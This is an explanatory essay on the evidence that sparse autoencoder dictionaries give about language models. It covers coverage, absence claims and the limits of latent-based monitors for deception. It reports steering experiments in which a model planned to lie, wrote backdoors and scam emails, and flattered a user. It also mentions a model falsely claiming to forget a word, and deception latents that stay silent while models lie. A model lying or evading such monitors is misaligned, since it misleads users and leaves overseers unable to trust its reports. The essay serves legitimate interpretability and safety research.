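# Existence claims and coverage claims from sparse dictionaries of language models

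## Sparse dictionaries and the claims made from them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. These activations contain whatever the model has computed about the text by that point, but a person can learn almost nothing from the raw numbers.

To build a sparse dictionary, a small second network learns a very large set of directions and rebuilds each of a language model's activations as a mixture of a few of them. Some of these directions match things that people have words for. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found directions that activate on the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience and bugs in computer code, along with others for deception and biological weapons.

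People might draw three inferences from units of that last kind, each stronger than the one before. The first is that the dictionary contains a unit for deception. The second is that it contains units for most of what the model represents, so an auditor could check the list for problems. The third is that a model is not deceiving anyone if its deception unit stays inactive or its dictionary has no such unit. Evidence for the first is fairly easy to get. The other two need much more evidence because of how these dictionaries work.

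### Directions and superposition

An activation of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in that space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write this sum as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where the W's are directions and the x's are strengths. In a familiar example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

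If all the directions had to be at right angles, a space of *d* dimensions could hold only *d* concepts. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks. One network had to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present together, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rarely present, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

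An example shows why rarity matters. Suppose five feature directions are spaced evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, its two neighbours each get a false reading of 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, each cancels most of the other's reading, while feature 2, which sits between them, reads 0.62. The same clean-up then leaves only feature 2, although it is absent. The scheme therefore works as long as such collisions are uncommon, as they probably are in language. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about people with modest public presences, including several members of their own team, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

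Superposition also means we can't list a model's concepts by going through its neurons one at a time, because one neuron can help represent several unrelated concepts.

### The sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions after the fact. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained, an encoder turns the activation x into a strength for each unit *i*:

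fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the units' directions dᵢ and a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to how strongly each unit fires, and the constant λ sets its weight. Other designs drop the penalty and instead cap the number of units that can fire at once. The general definition in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also covers these designs.

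Papers often use the word "feature" both for the directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns and for whatever the model itself represents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) calls the learned directions latents and reserves "feature" for a concept the model operates on. A latent may encode a feature, but training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction and few active latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovery of the underlying structure as a separate outcome that needs its own test.

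A dictionary of three latents in two dimensions is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its decoder directions are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0), its encoder vectors are (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−1, 0), and all its constants are zero.

| Token | Activation x | Latent 1, "code" | Latent 2, "insecure code" | Latent 3, "recipes" | Rebuilt x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (5, 0) |
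| Insecure code | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0 | (3, 4) |
| A recipe | (−5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (−5, 0) |
| Something unusual | (5, −1) | 5.75 | 0 | 0 | (5.75, 0) |

With λ at 0.1, the loss on each of the first three tokens is 0.5, all from the penalty. The loss on the fourth is 0.58 from the penalty plus 1.56 from reconstruction error, which arises because no latent points downwards. The dictionary's reconstruction of the token therefore omits whatever the model stored in that direction.

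The second row shows a less obvious problem, called absorption. Suppose the model represents "this is code" along the first axis and "this has a flaw" along the second. An accurate description of the insecure token would then be 3 units of code plus 4 of flaw. A dictionary with one latent for each axis would rebuild the token just as exactly, but the penalty would apply to 7 units, compared with 5 for the dictionary in the table. Training therefore favours the table's version, in which the latent labelled "code" is zero on a token that is code. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a "math" latent that fails to fire where a more specific "algebra" latent fires instead.

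Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

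### Existence, coverage and absence

D denotes a dictionary, ℓ one of its latents, C a concept and S a set of concepts. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one".

| Claim | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some latent in the dictionary represents C | ∃ℓ in D: ℓ represents C |
| Coverage | A share p of the concepts in S have clean latents | (number of C in S for which ∃ℓ in D: ℓ is clean for C) ÷ (size of S) = p |
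| Absence | No latent for C turned up, or none fired, so C is not there | (no ℓ in D represents C) ⇒ the model lacks C; or (every ℓ for C reads 0 on x) ⇒ the model is not using C on x |

One good example is enough to establish an existence claim. It does not matter how the researcher found the latent or how many others looked like noise, so hand-picking is a legitimate method here. Templeton and colleagues wrote that the goal of their first four examples was "just to demonstrate that interpretable features exist", and they left stronger claims for later.

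The instance has to be good, and "represents" can mean something very weak. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) counts a concept as *detected* if some set of units covers practically all of its instances. By that standard, a latent that fires on every input detects every concept. The paper also defines a stricter standard, *separation*, which additionally requires at least one of the chosen units to stay inactive on inputs without the concept. Its error measure adds the instances missed to the inputs wrongly included. A clean latent, in the sense of the coverage claim, must make few errors of either kind.

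A coverage claim has no content until someone specifies S, the set of things to be covered. Readers can check the claim that a dictionary covers 80% of the chemical elements against a periodic table, but they can't check the claim that it covers 80% of the model's concepts, because nobody has ever listed those concepts. The share of a dictionary's latents that are easy to interpret doesn't measure coverage either, because it leaves out every concept that has no latent.

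Absence claims come in two kinds, which fail for different reasons. In the first kind, a search of the dictionary finds no latent for C. The strength of this evidence depends on coverage. Suppose an auditor starts at even odds that the model represents C, and the dictionary has latents for 60% of the concepts of that kind that the model represents. An empty search then lowers the probability from 50% to 29%. With 99% coverage, it would fall to 1%. For deception, even odds is too low a starting point, since a model trained on human writing almost certainly represents deception somehow. If the auditor starts at 95%, an empty search at 60% coverage still leaves a probability of 88%.

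A concept can be in a model even if the model's dictionary has no latent for it. Templeton and colleagues showed this directly with three dictionaries of the same layer of the same model. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents, while the smallest had nothing corresponding in that region. The model can also represent a concept through a combination of latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City without a latent for the city itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues list other possible reasons for a failed search: the choice of representation, the constraints built into the dictionary, the data it learned from and the encoding procedure. The concept's absence from the model is therefore only one possible explanation.

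In the second kind of absence, the dictionary has a latent for C, but the latent does not fire on the input in question. Measuring coverage does not help here, because the dictionary already covers C. The relevant measure is how often the latent fires when it should.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Imagine 10,000 passages, of which 100 contain the concept, and a latent that behaves as follows.

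| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Latent silent | 40 | 9,885 | 9,925 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Specificity is the share of firings on which the concept is present, 60 out of 75, or 80%. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's appearances on which the latent fires, 60 out of 100, or 60%. (Machine-learning papers usually call these precision and recall. In medicine "specificity" means something else, the share of negatives that a test correctly leaves alone, which here would be a flattering 99.8%.)

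Anyone who studies a latent by reading the passages on which it fires sees only the top row of the table. The 40 misses, which are the passages an auditor is looking for, are in the bottom row among 9,885 passages unrelated to the concept. When the latent does not fire, the chance that the concept is present falls from 1% to 0.4%.

Repeating the test may not help either, because the misses that absorption produces are not independent. If they were, the latent would read zero on five out of five passages containing the concept only about 1% of the time. But the "code" latent in the three-latent dictionary reads zero on every token at (3, 4), so repeating the test there adds no evidence.

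Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for selected latents by asking Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text fitted each latent's description. They found sensitivity harder to measure, partly because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by showing GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent, having it write ten more of the same kind, and counting how many of the new passages activated the latent. They applied this method to a dictionary of a million latents for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Human raters judged 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine passages, so poor imitation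 does not explain the failures.

The six per cent failure rate is modest, but it covers only the latents left after filtering. The filters had removed about four fifths of the original sample of 10,000, discarding rare latents and those that did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The test also measures each latent only against its own examples. A latent that fires on harmful requests only when they are in English could score perfectly, and an auditor who had labelled it "harmful requests" would be misled when it did not fire on a harmful request in Korean.

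Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider, which complicates absence claims. Widening a dictionary is the natural way to add missing latents, since wider dictionaries contain latents for rarer concepts. But it may also make it more common for latents to fail to activate when their concepts are present.

### In the dictionary, in the model, in use

The earthquake latents show that a concept can be in the model without being in a given dictionary. A dictionary can also contain a latent that may reflect the sparsity penalty more than anything in the model. The "insecure code" latent in the three-latent example is a mild case of this, because the dictionary merged two of the model's features into one latent.

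A model can also represent a concept without using it. Templeton and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of the deception latents they found, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying differ. A deception latent might fire, for example, because the model is summarising *Othello*.

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a latent by steering, which means setting the latent high or low and watching the output. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the latent can influence behaviour, but weaker evidence about what happens when nobody intervenes. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a known counterexample, in which an edited direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to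 the output with a part that affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit therefore changed the model's answer by a route the model did not otherwise use.

### The hope of listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues wanted coverage, demanding as it is, because they sought grounds for confidence that a model will never "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate". Examples of good behaviour cannot establish this, however many there are. A complete list of features might, they argued in 2022, because it would supply "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". It would also help with "unknown unknowns", the dangers that nobody has thought to search for.

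A footnote in the same paper makes the proposal more precise. A full list would make it easy to state that a model has no feature for deceptive behaviour, but Elhage and colleagues did not think this was the right goal, because a model that represents the world will represent its unsavoury parts. They preferred statements of the form "every deceptive-behaviour feature stays out of circuits X, Y and Z", where a circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out some computation. This is a better target because a model can satisfy it and still understand the deception in *Othello*. It is no easier to establish, though, because "every" includes features that the dictionary may have left out. If a model had ten million features and a dictionary captured 99% of them, 100,000 would remain unexamined, and a single deceptive-behaviour feature among them would make the statement false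 if it were in circuit X.

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to get such a list: build models without superposition, find the directions afterwards, or combine the two. Sparse autoencoders are an example of the second. They warned that all three begin to look very difficult for serious models, but the goal remained. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later described it as the analogue of an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

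Two of the leading interpretability teams have since changed their priorities. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing models completely towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

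Some researchers have begun to doubt that dictionaries were necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main role when their positive and negative activations were counted separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise found that most neurons in a related model have a single dominant role, though some mix several. If these findings hold up, they revive the simplest idea in the 2022 paper, that one could list the features of a network without superposition by listing its neurons.

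Even then the list would be incomplete. Cammarata puts the share not yet understood at 2 to 4%, which is small for most purposes but too large to support a claim that something never happens. A concept can also involve many neurons even if each neuron has only one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

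## Hand-picked latents for safety-relevant concepts

Templeton and colleagues searched their dictionary of 34 million latents because it was too large for anyone to read through. The safety-relevant latents they published are the ones they found by searching.

The researchers' main method was to give the model a prompt about a concept and see which latents fired most strongly on a chosen token. Descriptions of the latents, written by a language model, made the results quick to scan. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest latent was for the bridge itself, and the next was for the word "bridge" in several languages. Latents for punctuation, syntax or particular words often ranked highly too. To remove them, the researchers used several prompts about the concept and kept only the latents that fired on all of them. They often added negative prompts, which lacked the concept,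 and discarded latents that fired on those. Sometimes a Claude model wrote the prompts, for instance examples of "AIs pretending to be good".

They found the unsafe-code latent by training a linear classifier on the latents' activations for a small set of secure and vulnerable programs, to see which latents separated the two groups.

For refusals they used attribution, an estimate of how much a latent contributes to the model's choice of one next token over another. If g is the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' scores, taken with respect to the activation, then the attribution of latent *i* is

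aᵢ = fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · g)

A latent's attribution for a chosen token is its strength multiplied by how far its direction pushes towards that token. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the latent with the highest attribution for "cannot" in the model's reply was one that fires on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence.

### What the researchers showed for each latent

For each latent, Templeton and colleagues printed excerpts from the 20 inputs that activated it most strongly, and they also steered many of the latents. To steer, they split the activation at every token into the dictionary's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed one latent in the reconstruction, added the error back and ran the rest of the model. Visible effects usually required values outside the latent's natural range, so they expressed the settings as multiples of the highest value seen in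 the training data. At extreme settings, such as 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

| Latent | Content of the top examples | Published steering result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities | At 5×, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow and did not free its memory |
| Backdoors | Discussion of hidden ways into software | The model wrote a backdoor that opened a port and sent out the user's input |
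| Sycophantic praise | Flattery of emperors and masters | At 5×, the model called a user a genius for "inventing" the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | Covert operations, anonymity | At 5×, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | Fraudulent requests and offers of money | At 10×, the model wrote a scam email that it normally refuses to write |
| Treacherous turns | People and firms that turn on others after getting what they want | None |
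| Biological weapons | Pathogens as weapons, and changes that make them more dangerous | None |

The latents with the most alarming names have the least supporting evidence. In AI safety, a treacherous turn happens when an AI that behaved well while weak stops doing so because it has become strong enough. The printed examples for the treacherous turn latent include a company that changes its behaviour after an acquisition, a platform that introduces advertisements once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who goes back on a deal. An appendix describes the latent more plainly as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which fits these examples better.

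Templeton and colleagues also tested whether these steering effects required a dictionary. They took seven cases in which a latent had steered the model successfully and built a comparison direction for each by subtracting the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. The comparison direction worked about as well as the latent in two cases. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the latent worked. The test was biased towards the dictionary, though, because the researchers picked cases where the latent had already succeeded and built each comparison direction from very few examples. They warned that with more data, directions made without a dictionary might do as well or better.

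### The code-error latent

Templeton and colleagues made a more careful case for a latent that fires on mistakes in code. They began with a short Python function meant to add two numbers, `left` and `right`, but with the second misspelled as `rihgt`. One latent fired almost continuously from the misspelling onwards.

A single example fits many hypotheses. The latent might have been responding to Python errors, misspellings or just that string of letters. The researchers put the same bug into C and Scheme programs, and the latent fired there too, which ruled out a latent for Python alone. When they put the same misspelling into English walking directions, "turn rihgt", the latent did not fire. This test was the most informative, because a general typo detector would have fired.

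Next they tried mistakes that weren't misspellings. The latent fired on a division by zero and on a function call to repeat a word −1 times. In ordinary text it also fired on array overflows, attempts to write to a null pointer, and programs that exited with an error code. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code.

So far the researchers had shown only that the latent responds to errors, so they tested its effect on the model separately. With a correct program in the prompt and the latent set to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message. With the buggy program in the prompt and the latent set to −5 times its maximum, the model gave the answer 3, as if the bug were not there. When the researchers also added the marker that invites a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. They called this last result delicate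 because it depended on the details of the prompt.

Together these experiments support a strong existence claim. But in a footnote the researchers said they had not shown that the latent "exhaustively represents all forms of errors in code", and they suspected that many other latents represented different kinds of error. The latent's failure to activate is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct.

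### A ladder of existence claims

The claim "this dictionary has a latent for C" can be weak or strong, depending on how much "for" is supposed to mean.

| Rung | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | The inputs with the highest readings contain C | What the latent does on all its other firings |
| Specificity | C is usually present when the latent fires, whether strongly or weakly | How many cases of C the latent misses |
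| Sensitivity | The latent fires on most cases of C | Whether the latent affects the output |
| Causal effect | Changing the latent changes the output as C would predict | Whether the model relies on the latent when nobody intervenes |

Most of the safety-relevant latents, including those for unsafe code, backdoors, sycophantic praise, secrecy and scam emails, have fitting top examples and a causal effect, which is the top rung, but no published scores for specificity or sensitivity, the two middle rungs. The code-error latent also has a handful of contrasting cases, which give some initial evidence on both. The latents for treacherous turns and biological weapons have only fitting top examples, the lowest rung.

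Templeton and colleagues scored specificity in detail for four latents, which they chose for their simpler meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 firings of each on a scale from 0 (the label was irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the latent cleanly identified the text). The strongest firings all matched their labels well, and the match got worse as the firings weakened.

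They reported one basic check of sensitivity. On the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in each of six languages other than English, including Korean and Greek, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent. This is good evidence that the latent is not tied to English words, but an encyclopedia's opening sentence about the bridge is about the easiest test possible.

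For a monitor, the two middle rungs matter most, and steering experiments measure neither.

### Labels that fit only the strongest firings

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 LessWrong post, objects to naming latents after their top examples, and compares the bridge latent's name to calling water "the drowning liquid". The post estimates by eye from the published graph that less than 10% of the latent's firings are strong enough to fit its label. The researchers' own scale rates the bridge as irrelevant to the median text where the latent fires.

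A commenter replied that firings should count in proportion to their strength. Suppose a latent fires ten times at strength 20 on the bridge and 90 times at strength 1 on other things. The label is right for 10% of the firings but for 69% of the total activation. Templeton and colleagues had made the related point in the paper that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They had also observed that setting weak activations to zero could improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

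The reply works well for steering, where the researcher sets the latent high and weak activations don't matter, but it doesn't work for monitoring. The post describes a hypothetical system that shuts an AI down when the code-error latent fires too much. A low threshold would stop the AI for things that are not errors, and a high one would miss some real errors. The post includes no measurements for the code-error latent, so we don't know how bad this trade-off would be.

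### Picking a few latents out of millions

Hand-picked latents can support an existence claim but not a claim about a rate, which requires knowing the total number of searches. Twenty good latents could come from 20 searches or from 2,000, and Templeton and colleagues did not report how many of their searches failed. When they fixed a list of concepts in advance, as with the London boroughs, even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

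The LessWrong post shows how easily a list of examples can be turned into a rate. Its author took 22 safety-relevant latents that the paper listed for the 1-million dictionary and looked for counterparts among those listed for the 34-million one. Seven had a counterpart, and the author inferred that dictionaries do not find a consistent set of concepts. A commenter pointed out that both lists were selections, and was 80% confident that the larger dictionary held counterparts for at least some of the other 15. Because 7 out of 22 measures the overlap between two hand-picked lists, it is very little evidence about the dictionaries themselves.

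Even an existence claim can be wrong after a large search, because some latents will fit a few prompts by luck. Suppose that 200 latents each fire on half of all prompts, regardless of the concept. Each has a 1 in 64 chance of firing on three positive prompts and not on three negative ones, so about three of the 200 will pass. Each of these has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing again on ten new prompts, five positive and five negative. Testing latents on prompts not used in the search is therefore an easy way to rule out most lucky matches.

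Testing a latent on new prompts of the same kind won't catch every false match. If all the positive prompts about betrayal are set in royal courts, a latent for royal courts will still pass. The test also needs negative prompts that are set in royal courts but don't involve betrayal. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies this kind of check in physics. With 1,024 latents to search, the researchers expected some to match a concept by chance, and they rejected candidates whose apparent match another variable could explain. Most of the latents matched none of the concepts they tested.

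*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) borrows a statistical method that gives each latent a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the label. A latent counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label better than its knockoff by at least a set margin, chosen to limit the expected share of false discoveries. Enkhbayar applied the method to a dictionary for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, it selected 129 of the 512 latents tested.

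Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but this does not follow. A latent may fail this test because its signal is weak, or because it tracks something real but unrelated to film reviews. The 512 were the most active latents in a dictionary of 32,768, and a latent for a rare danger would probably not be among them.

Sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon that had been shown pictures of people. The paper argues that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives. For a hand-picked latent, one alternative is that an equally thorough search of an untrained model's dictionary would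 have found something just as convincing.

### Detecting a concept and steering it

A researcher who already knows a concept's direction can also choose the latent whose decoder direction is closest to it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested such matches in a toy model where the true features were known. The model compressed 32 features into eight numbers and kept 22 of the features. Bal trained a good dictionary and a deliberately poor one, matched each of the 22 features to its closest latent, and presented each feature on its own 500 times.

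In the poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) never fired. Bal calls such matches "acting-on-noise candidates" because a system that relied on one to detect its matched feature would be acting on a reading unrelated to that feature.

The paper's details do not support its abstract, which describes the 77% as a share of the matches that passed a standard test, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 between the two directions. On average, only 11% of the features in the poor configuration had a match that close, so most of the 17 would have failed. Bal's later rerun, which controlled the computation more tightly, is a fairer test. In the poor dictionary, 18 features passed the similarity test, and three of their latents never fired. In the good dictionary, all 22 passed, and two of their latents never fired. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, an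 early OpenAI model. Seven passed a looser test, too few to give a useful rate, and one of their latents never fired.

The two failures in the good dictionary were nearly perfect geometric matches, with similarities above 0.999. They arose because the toy model had stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The same thing happens in the earlier three-latent example if we delete the "recipes" latent. A recipe has the activation (−5, 0), and the "code" latent has the direction (1, 0). The two lie on the same line, so a comparison that ignores sign scores them as a perfect match. But the "code" latent stays at zero on every recipe because a latent can't go negative by itself, so it can't be used to detect recipes. It can still be used to steer towards them, because if a researcher forces it to −5, the dictionary rebuilds (−5, 0), the activation for a recipe.

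Bal found five cases like this across the two dictionaries. Steering through the matched latent moved the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the others on average, while removing the latent had no effect. The latents of Claude 3 Sonnet can't have this exact fault, since the searches found them by their firing. Still, a striking steering demonstration does not show that a latent is a good detector. Bal recommends testing a latent separately for monitoring and for steering, and repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the dictionary.

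In real models, a latent can track a behaviour but have little effect on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied four model-dictionary pairs using GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. In one example, a Gemma model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting the latent with the strongest statistical link to the behaviour to zero barely changed that probability. Setting the latent ranked 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403.

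They selected this example after the fact, but the overall results agree with it. When removing a latent had any effect, gradient-based estimates predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from statistical association. Data from ordinary prompts show how the output varies only within the range of activations those prompts produce, and an edit can push the activation outside that range. Templeton and colleagues had found a similar gap on two prompts, where the effect of removing a latent correlated at about 0.81 with its attribution but only 0.12 with its activation strength.

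### How strong the evidence is

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for four kinds of claim about latents. The table gives their criteria in shortened form.

| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the latent means | A label fits selected examples | The description predicts firing on unseen positive and negative examples | The description also survives near misses and counterexamples, and separates the latent from similar ones |
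| The latent predicts something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on held-out data, next to a relevant baseline | Predictions generalise, with equal supervision for rival methods and checks for confounding |
| The latent is part of a mechanism | Latents fire together, or behaviour changes without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
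| The latent gives control over a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects assessed | Matched baselines, and tests of robustness and persistence |

The survey grades claims, so one experiment can receive different grades for different claims. The descriptions of the treacherous-turn and bioweapons latents are weak by this standard because they rest on selected examples. The description of the code-error latent is better supported because the English misspelling is a real near miss, but the tests were few and the researchers devised them as they went along. The steering results look like moderate evidence about mechanism, and they meet one condition for the stronger grade because the researchers kept the reconstruction error in place. They are weak evidence that anyone can reliably control the model this way, because they are a few selected successes.

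Templeton and colleagues wrote that the "mere existence" of their safety-relevant latents should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, since one would expect training on varied human writing to produce such concepts. They also said they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful.

The researchers thought it more important to learn when the latents fire, but even then a firing can be hard to interpret. When they asked the model questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", the latents that fired most strongly included one for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They pointed out that the model could use such a latent while explaining that its training has made it harmless, so the firing is not necessarily a confession.

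In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to forget a word. It agreed, although it could not. They noticed that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this untruthful reply, and when they set it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and said that it could not forget. They had not predicted that this latent would be involved. An auditor watching only the latents with "deception" in their labels would have missed it, and audits of other models have found deception latents that stay inactive while the model lies.

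## Random samples of latents

To estimate how common interpretable latents are, researchers have to choose latents without looking at them first. If every latent on a list is equally likely to be chosen, the interpretable share of the sample estimates the interpretable share of that list, which is called the sampling frame. In most of these studies, the researchers removed some latents before scoring the rest, so the sampling frame is only part of the dictionary.

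### Ratings by people and by language models

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model. Their main dictionary had 4,096 latents for the layer's 512 neurons. One of the researchers scored a random set of latents and neurons blind. To avoid judging them by their top examples alone, the team divided each one's activation range into 11 equal intervals and scored the intervals separately. The rater formed an interpretation, then gave up to 14 points in total for confidence in it, how well it fitted the tokens where the latent fired, how well it fitted the tokens the latent made more likely to come next, and how specific it was.

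The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent interval scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. This is a large difference, but the evidence is weaker than the number of ratings might suggest, because many share a latent with other ratings and all come from one person. We also can't tell from the medians what share of latents scored above 8.

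Because rating by hand is slow, most later studies use automated interpretation. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then predict from each description how strongly the unit would fire on new text. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average. That average is enough to compare latents with neurons, but not to determine how many of the 100 latents were interpretable. Most could be moderately interpretable, or half could be highly interpretable and half not at all.

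*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reduced the computation needed for scoring by asking simpler questions. In *detection*, a judge model reads a description and predicts which passages make the latent fire. In *fuzzing*, some words in each passage are highlighted, and the judge predicts whether they are the words on which the latent fires. The researchers compared ways of writing descriptions on more than 500 latents, using 100 passages that activated each latent and 100 that did not, so guessing would be right half the time. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, and detection scores had one of 0.59.

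*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, similar to those of Paulo and colleagues. A typical description is therefore informative, but a judge using it is still wrong about one time in four. The description may be at fault. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation. It scored only 0.6 on detection because the inputs that activate it are complex, even though its effect on the output is simple.

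A score also depends on the mix of passages in the test. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scores 1,000 latents per dictionary. For each latent, the judge sees ten random passages, which rarely activate the latent, and four that do. A judge that always answered "does not fire" would score about 0.71. To reach 0.9, a judge must get at least 13 of the 14 right.

Tian and colleagues used this scoring in the largest of these samples. Of the 2,061 latents that passed their filters, 65% scored at least 0.9. Sampling error is about two percentage points either way. The filters add far more uncertainty, because nobody knows how the other 7,939 of the original 10,000 latents would have scored. The share of the original sample scoring at least 0.9 could be anywhere from 13%, if none of those latents did, to 93%, if all of them did.

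Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested latents without using descriptions. They read five short passages at a time, four that activated a latent and one that did not, and tried to pick the odd one out. Across 56 latents from four dictionaries for a small model, SmolLM2 135M, their average accuracy was 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. It rose to 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth of a latent's firings, so here too the weaker firings were harder to understand.

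| Study | Sample | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons | One researcher, blind | Median of 12 out of 14 for latents, 0 for neurons |
| Templeton and colleagues | 100 latents and 100 neurons | Claude 3 Opus | Latents significantly higher on average |
| Tian and colleagues | 2,061 latents left from 10,000 | A language model | 65% scored at least 0.9 |
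| Paulo and Belrose | 56 latents | The researchers | One third scored over 80%, one in seven under 30% |

We can't combine these results into one figure because each study uses its own standard for "interpretable". In all of them, random latents were much more interpretable than chance would predict, and in the two that included neurons, latents were much easier to interpret than neurons.

### What a sample can say about common and rare latents

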